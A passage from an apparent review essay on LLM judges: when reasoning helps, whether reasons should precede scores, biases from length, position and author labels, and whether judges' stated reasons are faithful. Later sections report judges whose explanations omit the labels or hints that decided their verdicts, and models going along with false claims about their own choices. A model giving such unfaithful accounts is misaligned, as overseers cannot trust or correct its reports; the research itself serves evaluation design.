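Thinking didn't help against every cue. When the prompt attributed an answer to Qwen3, ChatGPT or a human expert, consistency fell slightly with thinking on chat (97.7% to 96.9%) and hard chat (85.7% to 83.7%). The average across all four categories still rose, mainly because of a large gain on reasoning tasks. The small falls could be due to chance, but they give no evidence that thinking protects a judge from being swayed by an answer's supposed author when there is no clear error to find.

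### When there is something to check

Zhang and colleagues also compared judges with reasoning on and off, using several Qwen3 models and three collections of pairs. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. The gains were small on safety and knowledge questions, and in some cases accuracy fell.

They then read individual cases to find out why, and describe three patterns:

- **Reasoning helps when the judge has to verify something.** In mathematics and coding, it can check each intermediate step.
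- **Reasoning is redundant when the right choice is already apparent.** This was common with factual recall and short answers, where the two modes usually agreed.
- **Reasoning does harm when the judge widens the question.** It brings in considerations that have no bearing on which answer is better, and these can change the verdict.

The last pattern resembles the dilution effect in people. For example, a judge asked which of two answers gives the correct date of a treaty might start to weigh which one offers more historical background. These patterns come from selected examples, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how often irrelevant considerations changed a verdict. They also didn't vary presentation separately, so the results concern accuracy and are only indirect evidence about bias.

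A judge that doesn't know a drug's side effects can't learn them by writing out its reasoning about two answers, which may explain the weak results on knowledge questions. The reasoning may even make the verdict worse if it dwells on how precise the wrong answer sounds.

Legal answers seem to give judges more to check. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a collection of answers to Chinese legal questions, also compares judges with thinking on and off. Thinking usually improved accuracy, and the language the judge reasoned in made no consistent difference. The researchers suggest that thinking helps a judge detect unsupported claims and resist fluent writing. Both explanations are plausible, but the overall accuracy gain doesn't show how much each contributed.

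Since reasoning takes more compute and doesn't always help, Zhang and colleagues propose a router, a program that selects which pairs the judge should reason about. It is designed to maximize the number of correct verdicts while keeping average compute within a limit. For example, if a verdict takes 1 unit of compute without reasoning and 2.5 units with it, an average limit of 1.6 units allows reasoning on 40% of pairs, because 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6.

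Presentation could mislead a router too. The fruit sum might look like an easy choice between a complete professional answer and two hurried lines, so a router trained mostly on pairs in which the polished answer won might skip the reasoning. Zhang and colleagues reduce the general risk by giving more weight in training to the cases the router handles badly, which prepares it for data that differ from its training examples. They did not test it on pairs designed to look easier than they are.

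### Judges that give no reasons

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a comparison from October 2026, includes much newer judges. It tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each answer without producing any text, and seven ordinary language models, which wrote a short explanation before the verdict. Five of the language models were from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

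The researchers counted a bias when a cue clearly changed more than 5% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when they sent the same prompt again. With this correction, unsteady verdicts alone no longer make a judge look biased, which avoids the problem with the consistency figures for Qwen 3.

| Cue | Typed decision models with a bias (of 8) | 2026 language models with a bias (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
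| The answers swap places | 8 | 0 |
| Most people supposedly prefer the worse answer | 5 | 0 |
| A famous model supposedly wrote the worse answer | 3 | 0 |
| Padding makes the better answer longer | 3 | 5 |

The judges that explained their verdicts were less biased on the first three tests. Two of the typed decision models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, allow a closer comparison because they were built from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the judges that explained their verdicts. When the prompt included a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, Qwen changed 6 of 100 verdicts beyond chance, while the other two changed 26 and 27.

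These results don't establish that explanations protect against popular opinion, because the developers had also retrained the two models to make decisions, the request had a different format, and the verdict came from a probability instead of written text. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* acknowledges that the design can't show which of these differences brought the biases back. Testing Qwen3.8-27B with a prompt that asks only for "A" or "B" would separate the effect of the missing explanation from that of the retraining.

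Evidence also suggests that explanations don't change which pairs are most likely to mislead a judge, though they may make a changed verdict less likely overall. When researchers modelled how likely each prompt was to make a judge change its verdict, the results for the typed decision models and the 2026 language models had a correlation of 0.95.

All five 2026 language models tended to mark down a padded answer even when it was the better one, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. The prompt told every judge to ignore length, so the newer models may have overcorrected. They may also have treated padding as a fault, which would be reasonable if a user wanted a concise answer. Either way, Soumik's finding that a fuller analysis increases the preference for longer answers may not hold for newer models.

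Explanations did little to reduce the bias from an emotional tone, which affected both kinds of judge. On the questions with definite answers, the cues together lowered accuracy by 12 to 17 percentage points for the 2026 language models and by 7 to 16 points for the typed decision models. However, GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten these answers and may have made some of them less clear as well as more emotional.

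### Judges of short stories

Fiction usually has no errors for a judge to find. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story by a model trained to reason and one by a model without that training. A combination of five judge configurations preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, but seven human readers preferred it in only 55.2% of their votes.

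The reasoning models wrote the stories, and only one of the five judge configurations used chain-of-thought, so this is not a result about judges that reason. Each configuration scored the stories separately on qualities such as empathy and engagement, and the combined judge used the chain-of-thought version only for narrative complexity.

The chain-of-thought judge favoured the reasoning models least. When it gave two stories different scores, it favoured the reasoning model's story 87.4% of the time on average. That figure was 98.8% for the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, with the same number of examples but no chain-of-thought. Human readers, who couldn't declare ties, preferred the reasoning model's story in 58.0% of their votes on these qualities.

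Writing out its reasoning may have brought the judge a little closer to the readers' judgments, but the evidence is weak. The chain-of-thought judge gave both stories the same authenticity score in 52 of 60 pairs. On the other four qualities combined, the reasoning model still won less often when the judge used chain-of-thought (87% of untied comparisons) than when it didn't (99%). In an earlier test against human ratings of other stories, however, the chain-of-thought judge agreed with people slightly less well (a correlation of 0.56 versus 0.58).

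Part of the judges' preference seems to come from style. They tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than those of GPT-4o, the model it was compared with. But sentence length can't explain all of the preference. Stories by DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 had sentences of almost equal length, and the combined judge still chose the reasoning model, R1, in 19 of 20 pairs. Human readers tended to prefer V3, giving R1 42.9% of their votes.

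The readers also disagreed with one another nearly as often as if they had voted at random, so their average is a poor standard for correctness, and a judge that departs from it isn't necessarily wrong. The judges' uniformity is suspicious, however, because people differed so much about the same stories.

### Telling a judge what to reason about

A judge given only a general instruction to reason can write about anything. Yin and colleagues tried directing the reasoning of three newer judges (Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4) at the bias itself. In one method, the prompt warned the judge about a particular bias before it compared the answers. In the other, the judge gave a verdict, critiqued it for signs of that bias, and then decided again.

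The table shows how often each judge chose the correct answer when the wrong one had the misleading feature.

| Judge and misleading feature | Ordinary prompt | Warning first | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, invented citations | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, length | 95.0% | 94.4% | 95.8% |
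| gpt-oss-120b, formatting | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, invented citations | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4, length | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Gemma 4, formatting | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemma 4, invented citations | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

Warnings helped considerably with invented citations but did almost nothing about length and formatting. Self-critique helped with all three, especially for judges that had initially done badly. Some of the gains are tiny. On formatting, for example, Claude gave 4 more correct verdicts out of 500.

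The critique had to be fairly specific to help much. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced its verdict, accuracy on the pairs with misleading length was 94.8%, hardly better than with the ordinary prompt. Giving Claude definitions of seven biases, without saying which one applied, raised accuracy to 97.8%. A developer who doesn't know which feature will mislead the judge could therefore supply a list of biases, although the list made no difference for formatting.

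When critiquing its own verdicts, Claude also missed errors that it had the information to correct. Invented citations had misled it on 106 pairs. It reached the correct verdict on only 28 of these after self-critique, compared with 62 when it was warned beforehand. In its critiques, Claude typically recognised that the citation was invented and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict was unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

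The judges kept their default reasoning throughout, so the experiment shows the effect of a developer directing a judge's reasoning, not the effect of reasoning itself.

Another problem with the design is that the headers, confident wording and citations were always in the wrong answer, so a judge that marked down every answer with a citation would have scored perfectly on the pairs with citations. This is a real risk, because the judges in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* often ruled against an answer when it contained an invented citation, even if it was the better one. Pairs with accurate citations in the correct answer would show whether a warning or a critique makes judges check the content or just mark down answers with citations.

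## Reasons before the score or after it

A model judge's reasons can affect its score only if it writes them before the score, because it generates each token (a word or part of a word) from only the prompt and the tokens already written.

Let x be the answer or pair of answers, r the judge's reasons and s the score or verdict. If the judge writes its reasons first, the probability of each score is

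p(s | x) = Σᵣ p(r | x) p(s | x, r)

The sum covers every set of reasons the judge might write. Suppose a judge redoes the arithmetic of the fruit problem in 40% of its analyses and chooses the correct answer, 490, in 95% of those cases. In the other 60%, it compares the layouts and chooses 490 only 30% of the time. Its overall probability of choosing 490 is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.56. The developer can raise that figure by getting the judge to redo the arithmetic more often.

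If the judge writes the score first, it draws the score from p(s | x) and then its reasons from p(r | x, s), so the reasons can't change the score. The explanation may show that 490 is right, but a program that reads the first token will still record a win for 290.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how often four small judge models reverse their opening verdict as they keep writing. For each judge, they took 300 pairs on which it opened by naming the better answer, and let it continue. Among the pairs with a clear final verdict, Qwen3-4B switched to the other answer in 5.5%, Phi-3.5-mini in 5.4%, Qwen3-8B in 2.8% and Llama-3.1-8B in none.

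The two orders could in principle give the same results, since p(r | x) p(s | x, r) and p(s | x) p(r | x, s) both equal the joint probability p(r, s | x), but in practice a judge's behaviour in the two formats need not match. A judge that gives its score first has to do all the arithmetic within the fixed computation the model spends on one token, whereas a judge that writes an analysis first can write down an intermediate result such as "290 pears" and use it in later steps.

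Whether the score or the reasons come first on the form matters much less for a model that reasons privately before filling it in. A score that comes first can still depend on that private reasoning, though not on the visible reasons written after it. Villuri and colleagues switched off Qwen3's private reasoning, so their results apply to judges that answer straight away.

### The effect of asking for an explanation

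An instruction to explain can affect the score even when the score comes first, because the instruction is already in the prompt. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to rate news summaries and chat replies under four instructions. The table shows how closely some of its ratings correlated with human ratings. "Groundedness" means whether a reply used the facts supplied.

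| Instruction | Summaries: coherence | Summaries: relevance | Replies: groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give only a score | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Answer freely | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Score, then explain | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Analyse, then score | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.73 |

Neither order was clearly better overall, but both usually did better than asking for a score alone. Chiang and Lee suggest that asking for an explanation leads ChatGPT to give ratings that are easier to explain, and that these tend to match people's ratings.

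In the second row, ChatGPT could answer freely and still mostly replied with a bare number, yet the correlation rose for coherence and groundedness. Part of the gain may therefore come from dropping the words "score only". Small changes in wording can move a judge's scores even when its output looks the same, which is a problem for any experiment that changes the wording along with the order.

### Two experiments on dialogues

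In Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), *LLM as a Scorer*, GPT models rated 25 sets of machine-written dialogues for faults such as repetition and contradiction, on a scale from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems). In one setting, writing the reasons before the score made GPT-4 harsher, raising its average from 3.26 to 5.34.

The order influenced the scores, but the researchers did not compare them with human ratings, so it is unclear which scores were more accurate. Scores from a newer version of GPT-4 hardly changed (7.69 with the score first, 7.54 with the reasons first). The prompt also contained special rules, such as giving more weight to the number of issues than to their impact. When the researchers removed these rules and retested one set of dialogues, the order made less difference. Writing the reasons first may have helped the older model apply the rules.

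Jia, Komma and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement*, did have human ratings. They asked a small model, Falcon-7b, whether customers would be satisfied with a dialogue, and it did better on 85% of their metrics when it wrote its analysis before its score. Those metrics all came from the same set of ratings and many of them overlap, so the 85% is weaker evidence than it sounds.

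When the model rated first, it labelled nearly every dialogue unsatisfactory and recognised only 1% of the good ones. With analysis first, it recognised 39% of the good ones and 86% of the bad ones, and its accuracy rose from 59% to 67%. But the analysis-first prompt also listed the customer's goal, the customer's feedback and the system's responses as things to consider, whereas the other prompt required only a rating and a brief explanation. The list alone might have improved the ratings.

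### Small models that learn from supplied reasons

An essay-scoring system had the opposite result. In Do, Ryu and Lee (2025), *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring*, a large model wrote rationales for scores that people had given to essays. A much smaller model then learned to produce both scores and rationales. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human scores averaged 0.711 when it wrote the score first, 0.682 when it wrote the rationale first, and 0.664 when it had learned from scores alone.

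The training probably explains the difference. The large model wrote each rationale to fit a score it already knew, so it was sampling from p(r | x, s). A small model that writes the rationale first has to imitate these rationales without knowing the score, and any mistake it makes can then lead to a wrong score. When the score comes first, learning to write the rationales can still teach the model which features of an essay go with which score, even if the rationales it writes are poor.

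*Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace, 2024) tested this idea on multiple-choice questions. GPT-2, a small early model, got 63.1% right on one set of questions when trained on answers alone, 67.2% with rationales before the answers and 70.9% with rationales after them. When the researchers shuffled the words in each rationale into nonsense, accuracy hardly changed if the rationale came after the answer (69.6%) but fell to 34.6% if it came before. The rationales placed last evidently helped by supplying relevant words, not an argument for the model to follow.

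These results are therefore a poor guide for developers who only prompt a large model to act as a judge. That model has not learned from the reasons it will write, so they can affect its score only if it writes them before the score.

### Tests of order since late 2025

Newer evidence on prompted judges also conflicts. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges decide whether answers to medical and scientific questions met specific criteria. They compared giving a critique before the verdict, giving one after it, and giving the verdict alone. They counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority vote of three stronger models.

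Verdict first was the most accurate format in five of eight settings. This is weak evidence that it is better, because a given format would come top at least that often about 9% of the time if all three were equally good and the settings were independent. Verdict first also made the judges more lenient than critique first did, approving more of the answers that met a criterion and more of those that didn't. That is a drawback for someone who mainly wants to catch errors.

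When the researchers used the verdicts to train other models, putting the verdict first produced the best model in 12 of 16 comparisons. The advantage was largest with the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge can write an inaccurate critique and then follow it. However, their verdict-first prompt asked for a "brief justification", while the critique-first prompt asked for an explanation without specifying that it should be brief. Longer critiques may have given the weaker judge more chances to make mistakes.

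Giving reasons before the score also did worst in Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *BoRP*. Three judges rated how satisfactory conversations with a chat product were, on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows the judges' agreement with experts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Judge | Reasons first | Score first | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.245 | 0.564 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.620 |
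| Qwen3-Max | 0.690 | 0.733 | 0.697 |

The collapse in Qwen2.5-14B's agreement with the experts is less severe than it looks, because its correlation with them fell only from 0.577 with the score first to 0.476 with reasons first. A uniform shift in scores can lower agreement without changing correlation, so much of the loss may have come from using the scale differently, for example by scoring everything too low. In that case, the judge would still rank conversations moderately well but be a bad choice for deciding which ones pass.

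*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that removing the explanation before the verdict made most judges less consistent, which favours putting reasons first. A judge was consistent if it preferred the same answer when it scored two answers separately and when it compared them directly. On difficult pairs, Qwen3-30B did 52% worse on this measure without the explanation, while a few of the strongest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, stayed about the same or improved slightly. The test did not measure whether the consistent verdicts were right.

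Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the tasks. Customer satisfaction is largely an overall impression, and a judge that has to put it into words may focus on a minor complaint. Comparing two long answers takes more reasoning, which a judge can do in writing.

### What a single analysis leaves out

Before a judge model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could give. Most developers use only the most likely score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the probability-weighted average was more accurate than the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. It also found that chain-of-thought narrows the spread of probabilities and can destroy the information in it.

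Here is an invented example for the fruit sum, in which a judge scores each answer separately out of 9.

| Answer | Score 6 | Score 7 | Score 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 490, no analysis | 10% | 50% | 40% | 7.3 |
| Formatted 290, no analysis | 40% | 50% | 10% | 6.7 |
| Plain 490, after an analysis | 2% | 96% | 2% | 7.0 |
| Formatted 290, after an analysis | 2% | 96% | 2% | 7.0 |

Without an analysis, the most likely score for both answers is 7, but the averages show a slight preference for the correct one. In the last two rows, the judge has written that each answer is clear and deserves a 7, and the preference disappears. Narrowing the spread of scores like this does harm when the judge becomes more certain without learning anything. An analysis that found the missing 200 pears would also have narrowed the spread, but around a much lower score for the 290 answer.

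A standard formula shows what the judge loses:

Var(s | x) = E[Var(s | x, r)] + Var(E[s | x, r])

The first term is the average uncertainty that remains after the judge writes an analysis. The second is the disagreement between the analyses the judge might have written, which a developer can't see from a single analysis. Sampling many analyses and averaging their scores, as Chiang and Lee did with 20 ratings per item, would recover it but take many times as much computation.

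In experiments by Wang and colleagues, asking GPT-4o for a brief explanation before it scored single answers cut the typical spread of its scores from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Across four judges, scoring without an explanation was more accurate in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used the average score. Llama-3.1-8B gained most from combining the average score with no explanation. Dropping the explanation raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3% with the average score, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely score. The same change raised GPT-4o's accuracy by just 0.6 points with the average score and lowered it by 1.1 points with the most likely score.

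Smaller judges did benefit from writing an explanation when they picked the better of two answers without scoring them. Without an explanation, Llama's accuracy on that task fell from 74.2% to 68.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that direct comparison is harder for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the lost information. They tried only one short reasoning prompt in each setting, and none of the judges had the kind of reasoning training that is now common.

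*JudgeMoE* (2026), which combines judges' scores, provides some newer support for the advantage of probabilities. Probability-weighted scores had an average rank correlation of 0.310, compared with 0.263 for the written scores. Using both raised it to 0.367. But the spread can also reflect preferences unrelated to substance. In the invented example, the slight preference could just as easily have been for the boxed equations, and the average would have preserved that too.

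### Order and bias

None of these experiments measured whether the order of reasons and score changes a grader's preference for length or formatting. The fuller analysis that Soumik tested came before the verdict, but it also required more reasoning than the baseline. In Yin and colleagues' self-critique method, the critique came before the second verdict but also targeted a named bias, so the gains can't be credited to the order.

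Villuri and colleagues measured a different bias, the preference for an answer because of its position. They told three Qwen3 judges to reply with a single character, but on 12 to 49% of pairs the judges would have started with something else. For those pairs, the researchers compared two ways of getting a verdict. One took whichever of the two permitted letters was more likely as the first token, and the other let the judge write and took the verdict from its conclusion.

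On 924 such pairs, swapping the two answers reversed the judge's verdict 89.7% of the time when the verdict was forced and 47.5% when the judge could write first. In almost all of the forced reversals, the judge chose whichever answer appeared first. Accuracy barely differed in most settings, because the judges were close to guessing on these pairs either way, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the position bias. The effect of writing first may also help explain why position swayed all eight typed decision models, which write no explanation.

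Wang and colleagues, however, found that chain-of-thought made severe position bias more common. Both results could be right. A judge that has to choose before it can tell which answer is better may choose by position, but reasoning first may also turn a slight lean towards the first answer into a confident verdict.

### Where the comparison with people fails

Human graders seem to benefit from learning about a justification requirement before they read the evidence, while those who have already taken a position tend to defend it. Asking a model judge for reasons first or the score first doesn't reproduce these two conditions, because in both cases the prompt includes the requirement before the judge writes anything. The gain that Chiang and Lee found with the score first is closer to that of a person who has advance notice.

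Telling a human marker after grading that they must justify the grade is like sending an AI judge a second message that asks for reasons after its verdict. The marker can still recheck the sum and cross out the grade, but the judge can't change its first score unless the developer lets it decide again.

A model that explains a score after giving it is only continuing a text that already contains the score, though the explanation can read like a person defending a decision. Suppose a model judge gives a score of 490 a probability of 55% and a score of 290 a probability of 45%, then samples 290. Its explanation will probably argue for 290 without showing how close the choice was, whereas a human marker would probably remember having been that undecided.

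Wang and colleagues point out that such a rationale doesn't reflect the other verdicts the model judge could have given. They suggest having the judge write several rationales, each supporting a different verdict. This resembles Liu's instruction to Chinese judges to list the arguments on both sides, except that Liu's judges had not yet decided. To benefit in the same way, a model judge would have to read all its rationales and then give a new verdict.

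## Whether the stated reasons are the ones that decided the verdict

Reasons written before a verdict can influence it, but they may still leave out whatever decided it. Someone checking the reasons for bias may then miss it. A supervisor can overrule the verdict if a marker writes "I chose 290 because the boxed equations looked professional", but will see nothing wrong if the marker writes only that the working is clear.

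A reason can also be correct without being faithful. Suppose a marker picks the plain 490 because he dislikes long answers, notices the missing pears while filling in the form, and writes only about the pears. His stated reason gives a supervisor everything she needs to get this one grade right, but she would be wrong to conclude that he checks the arithmetic. His dislike of long answers will still count against the next student who writes a long, correct one.

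### What people say influenced them

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't report accurately on what affected their judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked.

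In another of their experiments, on the halo effect, students watched an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version, and rigid and distrustful of his students in the other. His appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both, yet most students who saw the warm version found them attractive and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students denied that their opinion of the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version reversed cause and effect, saying that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less.

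People also blamed things that had made no difference. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise didn't lower their ratings of the film, but 55% of the students said it had lowered at least one rating.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a judgment usually don't observe its cause, and instead report what they think would plausibly cause such a judgment. Their explanation is right when the real influence was both noticeable and plausible. A wrong total is both, so a marker who failed an answer because of one will probably say so. Neat equations are noticeable, but few people would consider them a plausible reason for believing a sum is correct, so a marker swayed by them will probably name something else.

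Nisbett and Wilson admitted that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Others may have been right that something else mattered more to them. Critics said that the paper never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of its studies used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one study found clear evidence that people knew something about what had influenced them.

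The best-known reply to Nisbett and Wilson came from the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute as typical of how polarised opinion on introspection had become. Ericsson and Simon defended what people report while working on a task, as distinct from their later answers about why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson's evidence concerns those later answers, given seconds or minutes after a judgment. There is little reason to doubt a marker who says "45% of 200 is 90" while working, since the marker is reporting a step. But the influence of the boxed equations may never become a thought the marker could report.

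### Reasons for a choice the grader didn't make

People can also explain a choice they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 annotators choose the better of two AI answers in each of 20 pairs. After each of ten choices, Wu showed them one answer on a new page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice. In four of the ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. The annotators objected to only 18 of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

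One annotator had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. When the page instead displayed the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the annotator praised its "specific and accurate information". Justifications like this one were as long as genuine ones and took as much time to write.

Some annotators may have noticed the swap and said nothing, since 40% showed some awareness of it during or after the task. The justification page also hid the other answer, so they had to rely on memory, and many may not have had a strong preference to remember. Even so, an employer who received these justifications could not have told which ones described a real choice.

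Wu ran a similar test on 15 language models, calmly telling each one that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. The models could still see their original reasons. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six went along with it in 4 to 33% of cases. When the first reply had contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, and three other models also became clearly easier to mislead. Written reasons can therefore help a model stick to its verdict, whether or not those reasons decided it.

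### Labels that change verdicts but not explanations

Researchers can test a model judge's reasons more directly by changing something irrelevant and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) did this with false labels. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better text in each of 200 pairs and gave a short reason. Half the pairs were answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit users' explanations of factual topics, and half were short stories from the LitBench collection.

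Below the texts, the prompt stated who had written each one (a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source) or when (1950 or 2025). The researchers then swapped the labels, changing nothing else. With "2025" on the first answer and "1950" on the second, GPT-4o chose the first answer for 72% of the ELI5 questions. With the dates reversed, it chose the first answer for 42%. At least 30 of its 100 verdicts must have changed, and more if some changed in the opposite direction. The table shows these differences in percentage points, all in favour of the label named first.

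| Labels | Judge | Factual answers | Short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 1950 | GPT-4o | 30 | 16 |
| 2025 or 1950 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 4 |
| Human or unknown | GPT-4o | 7 | 14 |
| Human or unknown | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 | 6 |
| Human or language model | GPT-4o | 4 | 16 |
| Human or language model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 22 |

GPT-4o also favoured experts over unknown sources by 18 points on factual answers. Each test used only 100 pairs, so chance could explain the smallest differences but not the largest.

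None of the roughly 3,400 justifications mentioned a label. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. A date can be relevant, since a medical explanation from 1950 may well be outdated. But a judge that relied on the date for that reason should have said so, so that readers could decide whether it mattered.

The prompt put the verdict before the explanation, so the experiment tests only explanations that judges add afterwards. The prompt also listed correctness and clarity as things to consider, which gave judges obvious terms for explaining any choice.

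*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, used the same format with six judges and added labels for the writer's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Most judges' reasons again left out the labels. Claude 3 Haiku's choices of stories shifted by 71 points when the dates were swapped, but its reasons never mentioned a date. For factual answers, though, 46% of Gemma 3 27B's reasons and 57% of Qwen3-235B's mentioned the dates. Their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points, so mentioning the label gave the reader a chance to object but didn't stop the label from influencing the choices.

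### When the reasoning comes first

Reasoning written before an answer is more revealing, but it also leaves things out. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with hints towards a wrong option. The hints included a claim that a Stanford professor believed in that option and a claim that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. The models switched to the suggested option 10,276 times.

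Claude Sonnet 4 classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The figure was 79.4% when the hint came from a supposedly stolen answer key, 53.9% when it came from the professor and 35.5% when it came from the earlier conversation. Of these hints, the professor's opinion is the most similar to information about who apparently wrote an answer. A different method, which counted certain key phrases as an acknowledgment, gave 97.3% for the professor. Models evidently often mention the professor without making clear that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

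Young also compared the models' private reasoning with the answers they showed users. A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the private reasoning and 28.6% of the displayed answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. If model judges behave the same way, a developer who saves only the explanation attached to the score will miss most of the evidence of bias. But the study used exam questions with blatant hints, and a judge may be less likely to detect that fluent writing is affecting its verdict.

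Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for subtler influences on models that screened job, loan and university applications and wrote out their reasoning. Their program used a language model to suggest features that might matter, then produced two versions of each application that differed in one feature. The program reported only features that changed decisions consistently and were cited in the reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

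One such feature, a formal tone, raised loan approvals by 3.3 percentage points with Gemma 3 12B and by 4.4 with Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4 also assessed two loan applications with the same finances, one of which included a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one reply it treated the debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, and in the other it found that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Each explanation seems reasonable when read alone. A judge could similarly call a two-line solution "concise" under one author's name and "incomplete" under another's.

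Asking for evidence before the verdict may make judges less likely to give reasons that didn't decide it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested five small judges on pairs of summaries with the same content, using three versions of the task. In the first, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. The second added four criteria to the prompt, such as accuracy and fluency. In the third, the judge first wrote notes that quoted or cited specific passages, then scored the summaries using only those notes.

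When the researchers padded one summary, its share of the verdicts rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with the simple prompt, 9 to 14 with the criteria, and 0 to 2 with the quoted evidence. Making the tone more confident had almost the same effect. Criteria alone seem to have given the judges more chances to reward length and confidence.

When they saw no labels, the judges that had to quote evidence correctly called 82 to 94% of the equal pairs ties. But the experiment doesn't show whether they would have chosen a winner if one summary had been better. Tapwal and colleagues also give no confidence intervals, so the small differences between judges may mean little.

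### Reasons that persuade their readers

Someone who reads a grader's reasons to check the verdict may end up believing them. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, studied this with 100 questions about social situations and everyday knowledge. For each question, they had GPT-4o argue for and against both the correct answer and a wrong one. People read one or both arguments about an answer, then rated its plausibility from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The comparison ratings, made without arguments, came from an earlier study with other participants.

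| Arguments read | Social, correct | Social, wrong | Everyday, correct | Everyday, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.11 | 2.34 | 4.35 | 2.41 |
| For the answer | 3.84 | 2.81 | 3.91 | 2.86 |
| Against the answer | 2.72 | 1.85 | 3.28 | 1.96 |
| Both | 3.36 | 2.39 | 3.70 | 2.24 |

The arguments contained no new evidence, only circumstances that would make an answer more or less likely. Yet an argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point. An argument for a correct answer lowered its rating, perhaps because defending something obvious as merely "plausible" makes people doubt it. The gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers is smaller in every row with arguments than in the first row, and it shrank by more than 40% when people read an argument in favour of each answer.

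Seventeen language models rated the same answers. Arguments for wrong answers raised the models' ratings of those answers by 0.8 to 1.0 points on average, about twice as much as they raised people's ratings. A second model may therefore be a poor safeguard against a persuasive justification from the first.

Stronger models can be better at resisting fluent reasoning, but this has a drawback. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) had judges decide whether another model's answers to factual questions were right, with and without seeing the reasoning behind them. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. In one test, only 23.2% of the answers were right. The table shows the judges' errors on that test, recalculated as shares of the wrong answers and of the correct ones.

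| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
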